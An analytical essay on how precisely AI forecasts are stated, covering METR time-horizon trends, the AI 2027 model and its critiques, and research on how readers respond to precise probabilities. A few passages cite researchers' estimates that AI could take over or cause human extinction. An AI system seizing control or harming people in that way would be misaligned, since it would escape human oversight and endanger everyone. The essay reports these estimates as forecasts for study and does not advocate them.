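A tenth of a day is 2.4 hours, but changing the tasks cut the estimate for models since 2023 by about 35 days, and the choice of starting year more than halves it. The decimals came from the fitting procedure. METR kept them in the appendix table but wrote 131 and 165 days in the main text.

The November figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, lies inside the January interval for models since 2023, so the two estimates alone don't establish that the trend has sped up. The choice of doubling time still matters for forecasts. The longest horizon for a public model in the November update was 27 hours, on new and harder tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would take 22 months to go from 27 hours to 2,000, roughly a year of human work. At 5.3 months, the upper end of the January interval, it would take 33 months.

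Two reanalyses examined the assumptions behind the curve. METR treats the average time of the people who finished a task as the task's exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) argues that this ignores people who failed, tasks that only a few people tried, and tasks whose length was a guess. Allowing for these changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a change of that size could still move an estimate of 3.6 months to anywhere from 3.2 to 4.0. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about 1.2 doublings, or four months of progress at the November rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also bias the doubling time.

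METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person, so each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. The second reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, some of the early growth in time horizons was easier to achieve than the later growth, and a single doubling time does not show the difference.

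Long tasks cause the most trouble because there are so few of them. In the January set, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she doesn't take the specific number literally. She relies more on the fact that the model solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

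Critics of the trend also give precise numbers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the ratios for the original AI 2027 scenario are 111 and 114. Gaps that wide are good evidence that benchmark tasks are easier than real work. But each ratio divides one uncertain estimate by another, so the difference between 111 and 114 means very little.

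### What a million simulations can't add

Suppose a program simulates 10,000 possible futures, and AI reaches some milestone by 2030 in 3,720 of them, or 37.2 percent. The standard error is √(0.372 × 0.628 / 10,000), about 0.5 percentage points, so another 10,000 runs might give 36.8 or 37.9. A million runs would cut the error to 0.05 points, making the decimal a reliable description of the program's output without adding any information about AI.

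The assumptions can affect a forecast far more than sampling error does. Suppose a forecaster is unsure which of two growth curves is right. The milestone arrives by 2030 in 60 percent of simulation runs with the first curve and 10 percent with the second. Her forecast is 35 percent if she weights the curves equally, and 40 percent if she gives the first curve a weight of 60 percent. That five-point difference is about a hundred times the sampling error of a million runs, yet she could hardly defend her choice of weights to the nearest ten points.

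The best-known case is the timelines model behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each chose ranges for the inputs, and the program repeatedly drew random values from those ranges to produce a smooth distribution of dates.

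One of their two methods extended METR's trend until it reached the horizon needed for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put that horizon at 1.5 months of human work and Lifland put it at ten years, which is 80 times as long, or 6.3 doublings. At the model's starting rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, that disagreement alone would put their dates more than two years apart.

### titotal's critique and the reply

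In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, aimed mainly at a "superexponential" curve to which each forecaster gave a probability of about 40 percent. On this curve, the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. An endless series of such doublings takes 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. A Reddit user reran the program with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is 60 billion times shorter, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

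The 10 percent was one of the most influential numbers in the model, but the original version included no uncertainty about it or about the starting horizon. More runs could not have revealed either problem, because every run used the same assumptions.

titotal then fitted two different three-parameter curves to METR's data, and both fitted closely. By 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six different stories about the trend, all arguably consistent with the data, put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never. METR had published only 11 data points at the time, too few to choose between them.

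For the second method, the write-up described fitting a curve to AI scores on a research engineering test to estimate when AI would match the best humans. The curve gave a range from early 2026 to early 2027, but the simulation didn't use it. Lifland had instead entered his own range of September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic had entered August 2025 to November 2026. The write-up listed these ranges in a table, as titotal later acknowledged, but a reader could easily have thought the dates came from the data.

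Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes and promised corrections. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they challenged critics to build a better model. The deeper disagreement was about complexity, with titotal arguing that a model with so many parameters needs strong evidence for its structure, while Lifland thought it important to make a best guess about every relevant factor. Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied that the critique wouldn't move their median much, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that it might.

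Both positions have merit. Leaving out a factor such as AI's own contribution to research is also a guess, because it assumes the factor has no effect. But a simulation combines weak guesses into a smooth curve that looks the same as one derived from good measurements, and here the inputs were the forecasters' judgements.

### How the forecast has changed since

By early 2026, some of the scenario's predictions had come due. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Their preferred ways of averaging gave 58 to 66 percent. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories, which they considered a worse measure, gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. By July, they had raised their estimate to about 75 percent based on new data.

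The project had meanwhile replaced the original model. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.) METR's revised tasks and newly tested models contributed to the change, and Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

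He also lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That is a difference of 1.6 doublings, which would bring the date forward by about six months if each doubling took a steady four months. "Mid-2028" is a fairer description than a median stated to the month, which would have hidden how much the date depended on one person's impression of one model.

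By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons, the project's main method, has "huge weaknesses". It's unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether growth is superexponential. A year earlier, titotal had attacked the superexponential curve. The project added methods that use AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their engineers. Its dates became only slightly earlier, but the authors felt somewhat more confident in them.

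The dates moved again in November. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and he expected it sooner than the others did. Less than three months later, all the authors thought 2027 likely. If they are right, the original scenario will have been close on timing even though its model had serious faults. But a roughly correct date wouldn't show that the superexponential curve was right, because many other curves lead to the same year.

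### From "about twice" to five months ahead

The November revision followed a METR investigation of how fast Anthropic's AI models are improving. METR concluded overall that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR also had a finer estimate of 1.9 times, based on Anthropic's combined score on a set of tests, which had gone from rising about 15 points a year to about 29.

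The 95 percent interval for that estimate was 1.5 to 2.8, but METR got a range of 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied how it estimated the difficulty of the test questions. The first range mainly reflects sampling error. The second includes some model error, and at its lower end the speed-up nearly disappears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding unreleased models had raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. 凤凰网 printed 1.9 in bold type, though it also gave both ranges. The extra digit came from METR's calculation, and the reporter chose to emphasise it over "about twice".

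METR also guessed that AI itself now accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this guess that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which is added to the baseline of 1. They then compared 1.7 with the AI 2027 scenario and concluded that reality was five months ahead of it.

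"Five months" is a much firmer statement than "perhaps 80 percent of about double". The same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of 1.24 times if total progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.6 times if it is three times as fast. Lifland and colleagues made the comparison conditional on METR being right and warned that their quickly written post might contain modelling errors. Someone who repeats only the five months leaves out the range, the condition and the warning, and readers can't infer them from the number.

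### One person's stated belief

When people state a belief without calculating it, they choose how precise to be. Evan Hubinger was deliberately coarse when he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at "above 10 percent". Listeners learn that he thinks the risk is large, but not whether he would say 12 percent or 40. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, was similarly coarse about dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports Christiano's view that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, but removes the digits in a heading by shortening this to "within a year".

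A round number can still seem firmer than its author intended. Teams at Anthropic once informally estimated a "roughly 30%" chance that, with three more months of work on drawing out its abilities, an AI model would pass a warning threshold in their tests for dangerous capabilities. In forum comments, Eli Lifland quotes a contributor to the estimate who thought people were reading far too much confidence into the 30 percent. The contributor was unsure partly because the company was still revising the thresholds. The figure was therefore partly a guess about how Anthropic would define the event, which rounding to the nearest ten doesn't convey.

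Very small probabilities have the opposite problem, because they look precise even when they are not. elifland also cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next 100 years at 1 in 10 million. As a percentage that is 0.00001, which has five decimal places but only one significant figure. Ng seems to have chosen a power of ten, which is about the coarsest step anyone uses. His estimate is still at least a million times lower than Hubinger's, even though it covers a century rather than a decade.

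## How readers may take precise AI forecasts, and how to report them

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that showed people the same AI forecast with more or fewer digits. The closest is a survey experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) summarises. Some of their 2,440 American participants read that AI capable of replacing many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group got no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing jobs, perhaps because it seemed more credible than a forecast of imminent disruption.

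The experiment varied how soon AI would arrive, not how precise the date was. Of the three years, 2026 is both the least round and the earliest, so we can't separate the effect of precision from the effect of timing. Menon and Zhang also didn't test how credible people found the forecasts. A test of precision would give some readers 2050 and others 2047 or 2053, then ask them how much the forecaster seemed to know. Until someone runs one, we have to infer the answer from research on other kinds of numbers.

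### From prices and trivia to one-off probabilities

People often state probabilities as round numbers. In an experiment in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), about 55 percent of the probabilities people gave were multiples of five, compared with the roughly 20 percent expected if they used all whole numbers equally. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, applies linguistic research on round numbers to probabilities, treating multiples of five as approximate and a figure like 52 percent as precise. A forecast of 37 percent should therefore stand out, as a price of $21 does among prices of $20.

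Readers then have to take the extra digit as a sign of confidence. Students did this with answers to factual questions, and people expected a building project to finish within a narrower window when they heard its length in weeks instead of years. These findings probably carry over to forecasts, because they seem to reflect how people use numbers in general.

The weakest inference is from a forecaster's confidence to their knowledge, because nobody can look up the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. Readers who keep this in mind may ignore the precision or think less of the forecaster. Others may give the forecaster undeserved credit, and they are unlikely to discover the mistake soon, because existential risk is a field with "slow accuracy feedback" (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*).

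In the most direct test with probabilities, Witteman and colleagues found that decimals made a cancer risk of about 2 percent slightly less believable. They also varied how thorough the risk calculator seemed, by asking some people 17 questions and others 11, but this had no significant effect on believability. The source was a website, not an expert, so the experiment doesn't settle whether precision adds credibility. Precise AI forecasts may gain a little credibility from their digits, but it wouldn't be surprising if they gained none.

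### Lay readers

A forecast can have a large effect on the public even when it is a round number. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of "above 10 percent" in support of a colleague's resignation post, which drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that people inside and outside the AI companies understand such numbers differently. Inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while to outsiders it sounds like an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

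Axios offers no survey evidence for this, but the problem is plausible, and rounding can't fix it. Readers who take "10 percent" as rounded to the nearest ten will think the forecaster means between 5 and 15 percent. But a researcher who uses it as shorthand for enormous uncertainty may find 2 or 40 percent almost as reasonable.

Lay readers also start from very different beliefs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard about the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60 percent category, far above the 5 percent median among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, so it doesn't represent the public. Still, a forecast of 37 percent would be lower than many of these people expected, and it would reassure them more if its precision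 made it a stronger anchor.

Something similar may have happened in the survey from AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which tested how different arguments changed people's estimates of AI risk. The argument from expert opinion did worst. It gave 5 percent as an example of what experts believe, and one commenter guessed that this figure lowered the estimates of people who had started higher. The survey didn't vary the figure, so it couldn't test this guess.

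People can also remember a number without believing it. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*, a review of medical studies, describes one in which people learned their own risk of cancer. When asked what they believed their risk was, they gave the number they remembered 45 percent of the time and a higher one 47 percent of the time. The choice between reporting 37 and 40 percent may matter little to readers who replace the forecast with their own number.

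### Specialist readers

Whether specialists distrust a forecast of 37.2 percent may depend on what they specialise in. Professional negotiators penalised very precise prices unless the seller gave a good reason for them. Car mechanics, who knew cars but rarely negotiated, did not penalise them. By analogy, an experienced forecaster who knows little about AI might object to the decimal, while an AI researcher who seldom reads forecasts might respond much as a lay reader would.

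Specialists with settled views probably won't change them because a forecast is stated more precisely. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters debate threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group persuaded the other much. People who hadn't already made their own forecasts might be easier to influence.

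Specialists have another reason to care about digits because they may use the number in their own calculations. A rounded figure can be a nuisance for them even if it gives a fairer impression of what the forecaster knows.

### The dispute over rounding

Critics such as Shendruk think that any number gives a hunch more authority than it deserves. Some people who worry about AI risk also dislike swapping estimates. One writer on AI risk, whom the AI 2027 team had interviewed for advice, complained in an online argument about the scenario's title that people trade timelines "as if they were astrological signs". The writer thought that made-up values of p(doom) had since taken their place, and that putting a year in the title would damage the team's credibility when that year came.

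Others replied that people who expect powerful AI soon should tell the public, who can then respond with suitable urgency and correct them if they are wrong. Another participant argued that the critic's own bets and remarks had already implied a date of around 2028 to 2030. When forecasters decline to give a number, readers may infer one, and an inferred number is harder to check later.

Staff at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities, another kind of rare disaster, asked whether their probabilities were "a little too precise". They defended the probabilities with evidence from geopolitical forecasting that forecasts lose information when words replace numbers, as Friedman and colleagues also found.

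Gregory Lewis, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing against rounding even very uncertain estimates. He would keep the best guess and separately describe its resilience, meaning how easily it might change. For example, a forecaster could give a 12 percent chance that the UN declares a famine in South Sudan this year, and add that five more hours of work would probably move the estimate by six percentage points.

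Rounding percentages to the nearest ten discards half the information, as Lewis says, if information is measured in bits, since picking one of 100 values takes log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits and picking one of ten takes 3.3. But the half it keeps is much more valuable, as commenters pointed out and Lewis accepted. Most people would rather learn that a forecast is in the thirties than that it ends in a seven.

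One commenter objected that a man in a pub would assume that someone who gave a 12.4 percent chance of famine in Sudan was an expert, even if the speaker knew nothing about the country. Lewis replied that listeners will anchor on whatever number they hear, so it might as well be the more accurate one. He suggested that saying "roughly 12 percent" might help, and conceded that "roughly 10 percent" sometimes conveys the speaker's view better. Neither had evidence about how such listeners respond, and the kidney cancer experiment is a reason to doubt that the precision would impress them so much.

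The LessWrong discussion of 31.5 percent shows the same problem from the speaker's side. Its author estimated, for a small prediction market, the chance that a randomly selected person could name seven dinosaur species. A string of guesses gave 30 percent. The author then allowed a 5 percent chance that something unusual, such as a participant teaching the others, would raise the chance of success to 60 percent. The result was 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.315.

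The author was willing to buy at any price below 31 and sell at any price above 32, but felt obliged to round the estimate and bid 30. The best estimate is what matters in a market, but a listener in conversation also needs to know how firm it is, and a single number can't reliably express both.

In a thought experiment from the same post, two astronauts must each report the chance that a strange coin lands heads. One flips it a thousand times and concludes that it is fair, while the other crashes hundreds of miles away and never sees it. Both could reasonably report 50 percent, and adding or removing digits would be a poor way to show how much more the first astronaut knows.

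The result of rounding also depends on the scale. Rounded to the nearest ten, 37.2 percent becomes 40 percent. The same chance expressed as odds is about 0.59 to 1, and rounding that to 0.6 gives 37.5 percent. A commenter used this to argue that rounding a probability has no principled basis. This is a good argument against treating the rounded number as the forecaster's real belief, but a weaker argument against using it in a headline, because nearly all readers there think in percentages.

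### What rounding does for memory, and what style guides advise

In the news experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people who had read precise numbers could recall them even approximately only 49 percent of the time. This suggests that readers often don't take in the digits they see, although Lewis's argument assumes that they do.

Rounding helped people remember the numbers, and it helped even more when they had to calculate with them. In one story, a university had admitted 28,752 of 41,282 applicants, or 30,000 of 40,000 in the rounded version, and participants estimated the percentage admitted. Across three such tasks, 60 percent of estimates based on round numbers were approximately right, compared with 27 percent of those based on precise numbers. Readers of round numbers also made fewer arithmetic mistakes.

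This supports rounding less strongly than it seems to. The precise numbers had four to six digits, and 37.2 is much easier to remember than 41,282. In the kidney cancer experiment, nearly everyone remembered the risk to within half its value, however many decimals it had. Nguyen and colleagues had also adjusted their figures so that rounding never changed one by more than 10 percent. Rounding 37.2 to 40 stays within that limit, but rounding 14.4 percent to 10 would cut it by almost a third.

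Published advice on rounding mostly concerns measured quantities. Nguyen and colleagues list the American Psychological Association, the Academy of Management and the European Association of Science Editors among the bodies that recommend two or three significant digits for results. In a handbook for journalists, Livingston and Voakes suggest at most one decimal place but admit that there are no firm rules. The statistician Ehrenberg argued for two digits because people can't reliably hold more in memory when interrupted, though he gave no experimental evidence for the rule.

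All of this advice would permit 37 percent, and most of it would permit 37.2. Witteman and colleagues recommend whole percentages for online risk calculators, which also gives 37. Intelligence analysts' seven standard terms are much coarser, each covering about 14 points if they divide the scale equally. None of these rules depends on the strength of the evidence, so a forecast can follow one and still be falsely precise.

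### Four ways to report 37.2 percent

Consider again the model in which AI reaches some milestone by 2030 in 37.2 percent of 10,000 simulated futures. Suppose that other assumptions its makers find reasonable would give anything from 25 to 50 percent. They could report the result in several ways:

| Practice | What readers see | Lay readers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round to the error | "About 40 percent" | Easy to remember, but seems firmer than it is | Lose detail they may need |
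| Keep the digits with a range | "37.2 percent (25 to 50)" | Little loss of trust, but may overlook the range's width | Can see that the decimal means little |
| Keep the digits with the reason | "37.2 percent, the share of simulated futures" | May find it informative or merely impressive | Less likely to suspect incompetence |
| Put exact figures in an annex | "About 40 percent", with details elsewhere | Same as rounding, unless someone quotes the annex | Get everything they need |

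Rounding to 40 would reduce accuracy very little, but "about 40 percent" suggests something like 35 to 45, a much narrower range than 25 to 50. The model is so uncertain that even one digit is hardly justified, so rounding to the nearest ten removes only some of the false precision.

Adding a range addresses this directly, and good evidence suggests that it does little harm. In an experiment reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read about an official estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the estimate. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

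| Average rating | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without significantly reducing trust in it or in the writers. The verbal warning reduced trust in both, although the drop in trust in the writers did not recur in a second experiment. The forecasting group AI Impacts concludes from this research, in its *Paper Summary*, that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public is fine.

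In the second experiment, Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, with no clear effect on how uncertain the number seemed. This is a problem for forecasts from simulations. The makers of the model could also give a range of 36.3 to 38.1 percent, which covers only the sampling error from 10,000 runs, and readers who pay little attention to width might take it as seriously as 25 to 50 percent. The forecaster therefore has to choose the range that reflects the doubtful assumptions, because readers may not notice that a narrower one leaves them out.

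These were also facts about the present, such as how many people were out of work. A range around a probability is harder to understand because the probability already expresses uncertainty. Some readers may also dislike ranges. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in several studies, 25 to 49 percent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took them as a sign of the opposite. Ranges for AI forecasts are often very wide, and *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports that very wide ranges may reduce trust, though the evidence is mixed.

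Forecasters could also use standard phrases instead of precise numbers. Egg Syntax (2024) suggests in *AIS terminology proposal* that AI safety researchers agree on terms for ranges of probability, especially when addressing the public. This would avoid false precision, but people vary widely in how they interpret words like "unlikely", so the terms would need numbers beside them.

Explaining the digits helped sellers with professional buyers, but the sellers' reasons supported the price. The reason here only explains where the decimal came from. That might still stop readers from crediting the forecaster with special knowledge, since precise prices lost their effect when people thought a computer had averaged them. But "10,000 simulations" may sound like a lot of evidence to someone who doesn't know that every run shares the same assumptions. A more useful explanation would add that another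 choice of growth curve could move the figure by ten points.

An annex suits readers who need the number for their own work. But a reporter can take the exact figure from the annex and omit the explanation, much as 凤凰网 emphasised METR's 1.9 over "about twice". No experiment seems to have tested annexes.

The makers of the model could write "about 40 percent, though other reasonable assumptions give 25 to 50" in the main text, and put 37.2 percent in an annex with the assumptions and the number of runs. This seems the best choice on present evidence because it gives lay readers a number they can remember and a range that probably won't reduce their trust much, while specialists still get the exact output.

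### Small probabilities

Catastrophe estimates well below 1 percent would round to zero, so keeping one significant figure is safer. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI would become 0.4 percent, a relative change of about 5 percent.

Small numbers may be especially easy to misremember. Many of the largest errors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment came from people who remembered the first digit but got the number of digits wrong, such as recalling 40,108 as 4,000. A similar mistake would turn 0.4 percent into 0.04 percent or 4 percent. Writing "4 in 1,000" beside the percentage might prevent this, although the experiment didn't test it.

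The format can matter far more than the digits, at least when people give their own estimates. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament, college graduates put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at a median of 2 percent. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then completed the phrase "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The examples may have lowered their answers, and the percentage format may have raised the earlier ones. Superforecasters and experts are probably less susceptible to these effects, but nobody had tested them in this way.

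Even the first digit of a small probability is doubtful. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities near 0 and 1. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who worked on the tournament, explains why it's so hard to find out whose forecast is right. If each event in a set has a one-in-a-billion chance, probably none will happen, and the person who said 1 percent will look about as accurate as the person who said one in a million.

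Karger thinks readers should consider both ratios and percentage points. Raising a forecast from 0.3 to 3 percent adds only 2.7 points but makes the expected damage ten times as large, while raising it from 50 to 60 percent adds ten points and increases the expected damage by only a fifth. Percentage points matter more to someone trying to keep a risk below a fixed level, such as 5 percent.

He advises checking whether a decision changes when you replace one group's forecast with the other's. For example, a $10,000 precaution against a $1 million loss pays for itself only if the chance of the loss is above 1 percent. It is worth buying at 3 percent but not at 0.3 percent, and the choice is the same whether the lower forecast is 0.38 or 0.4 percent.
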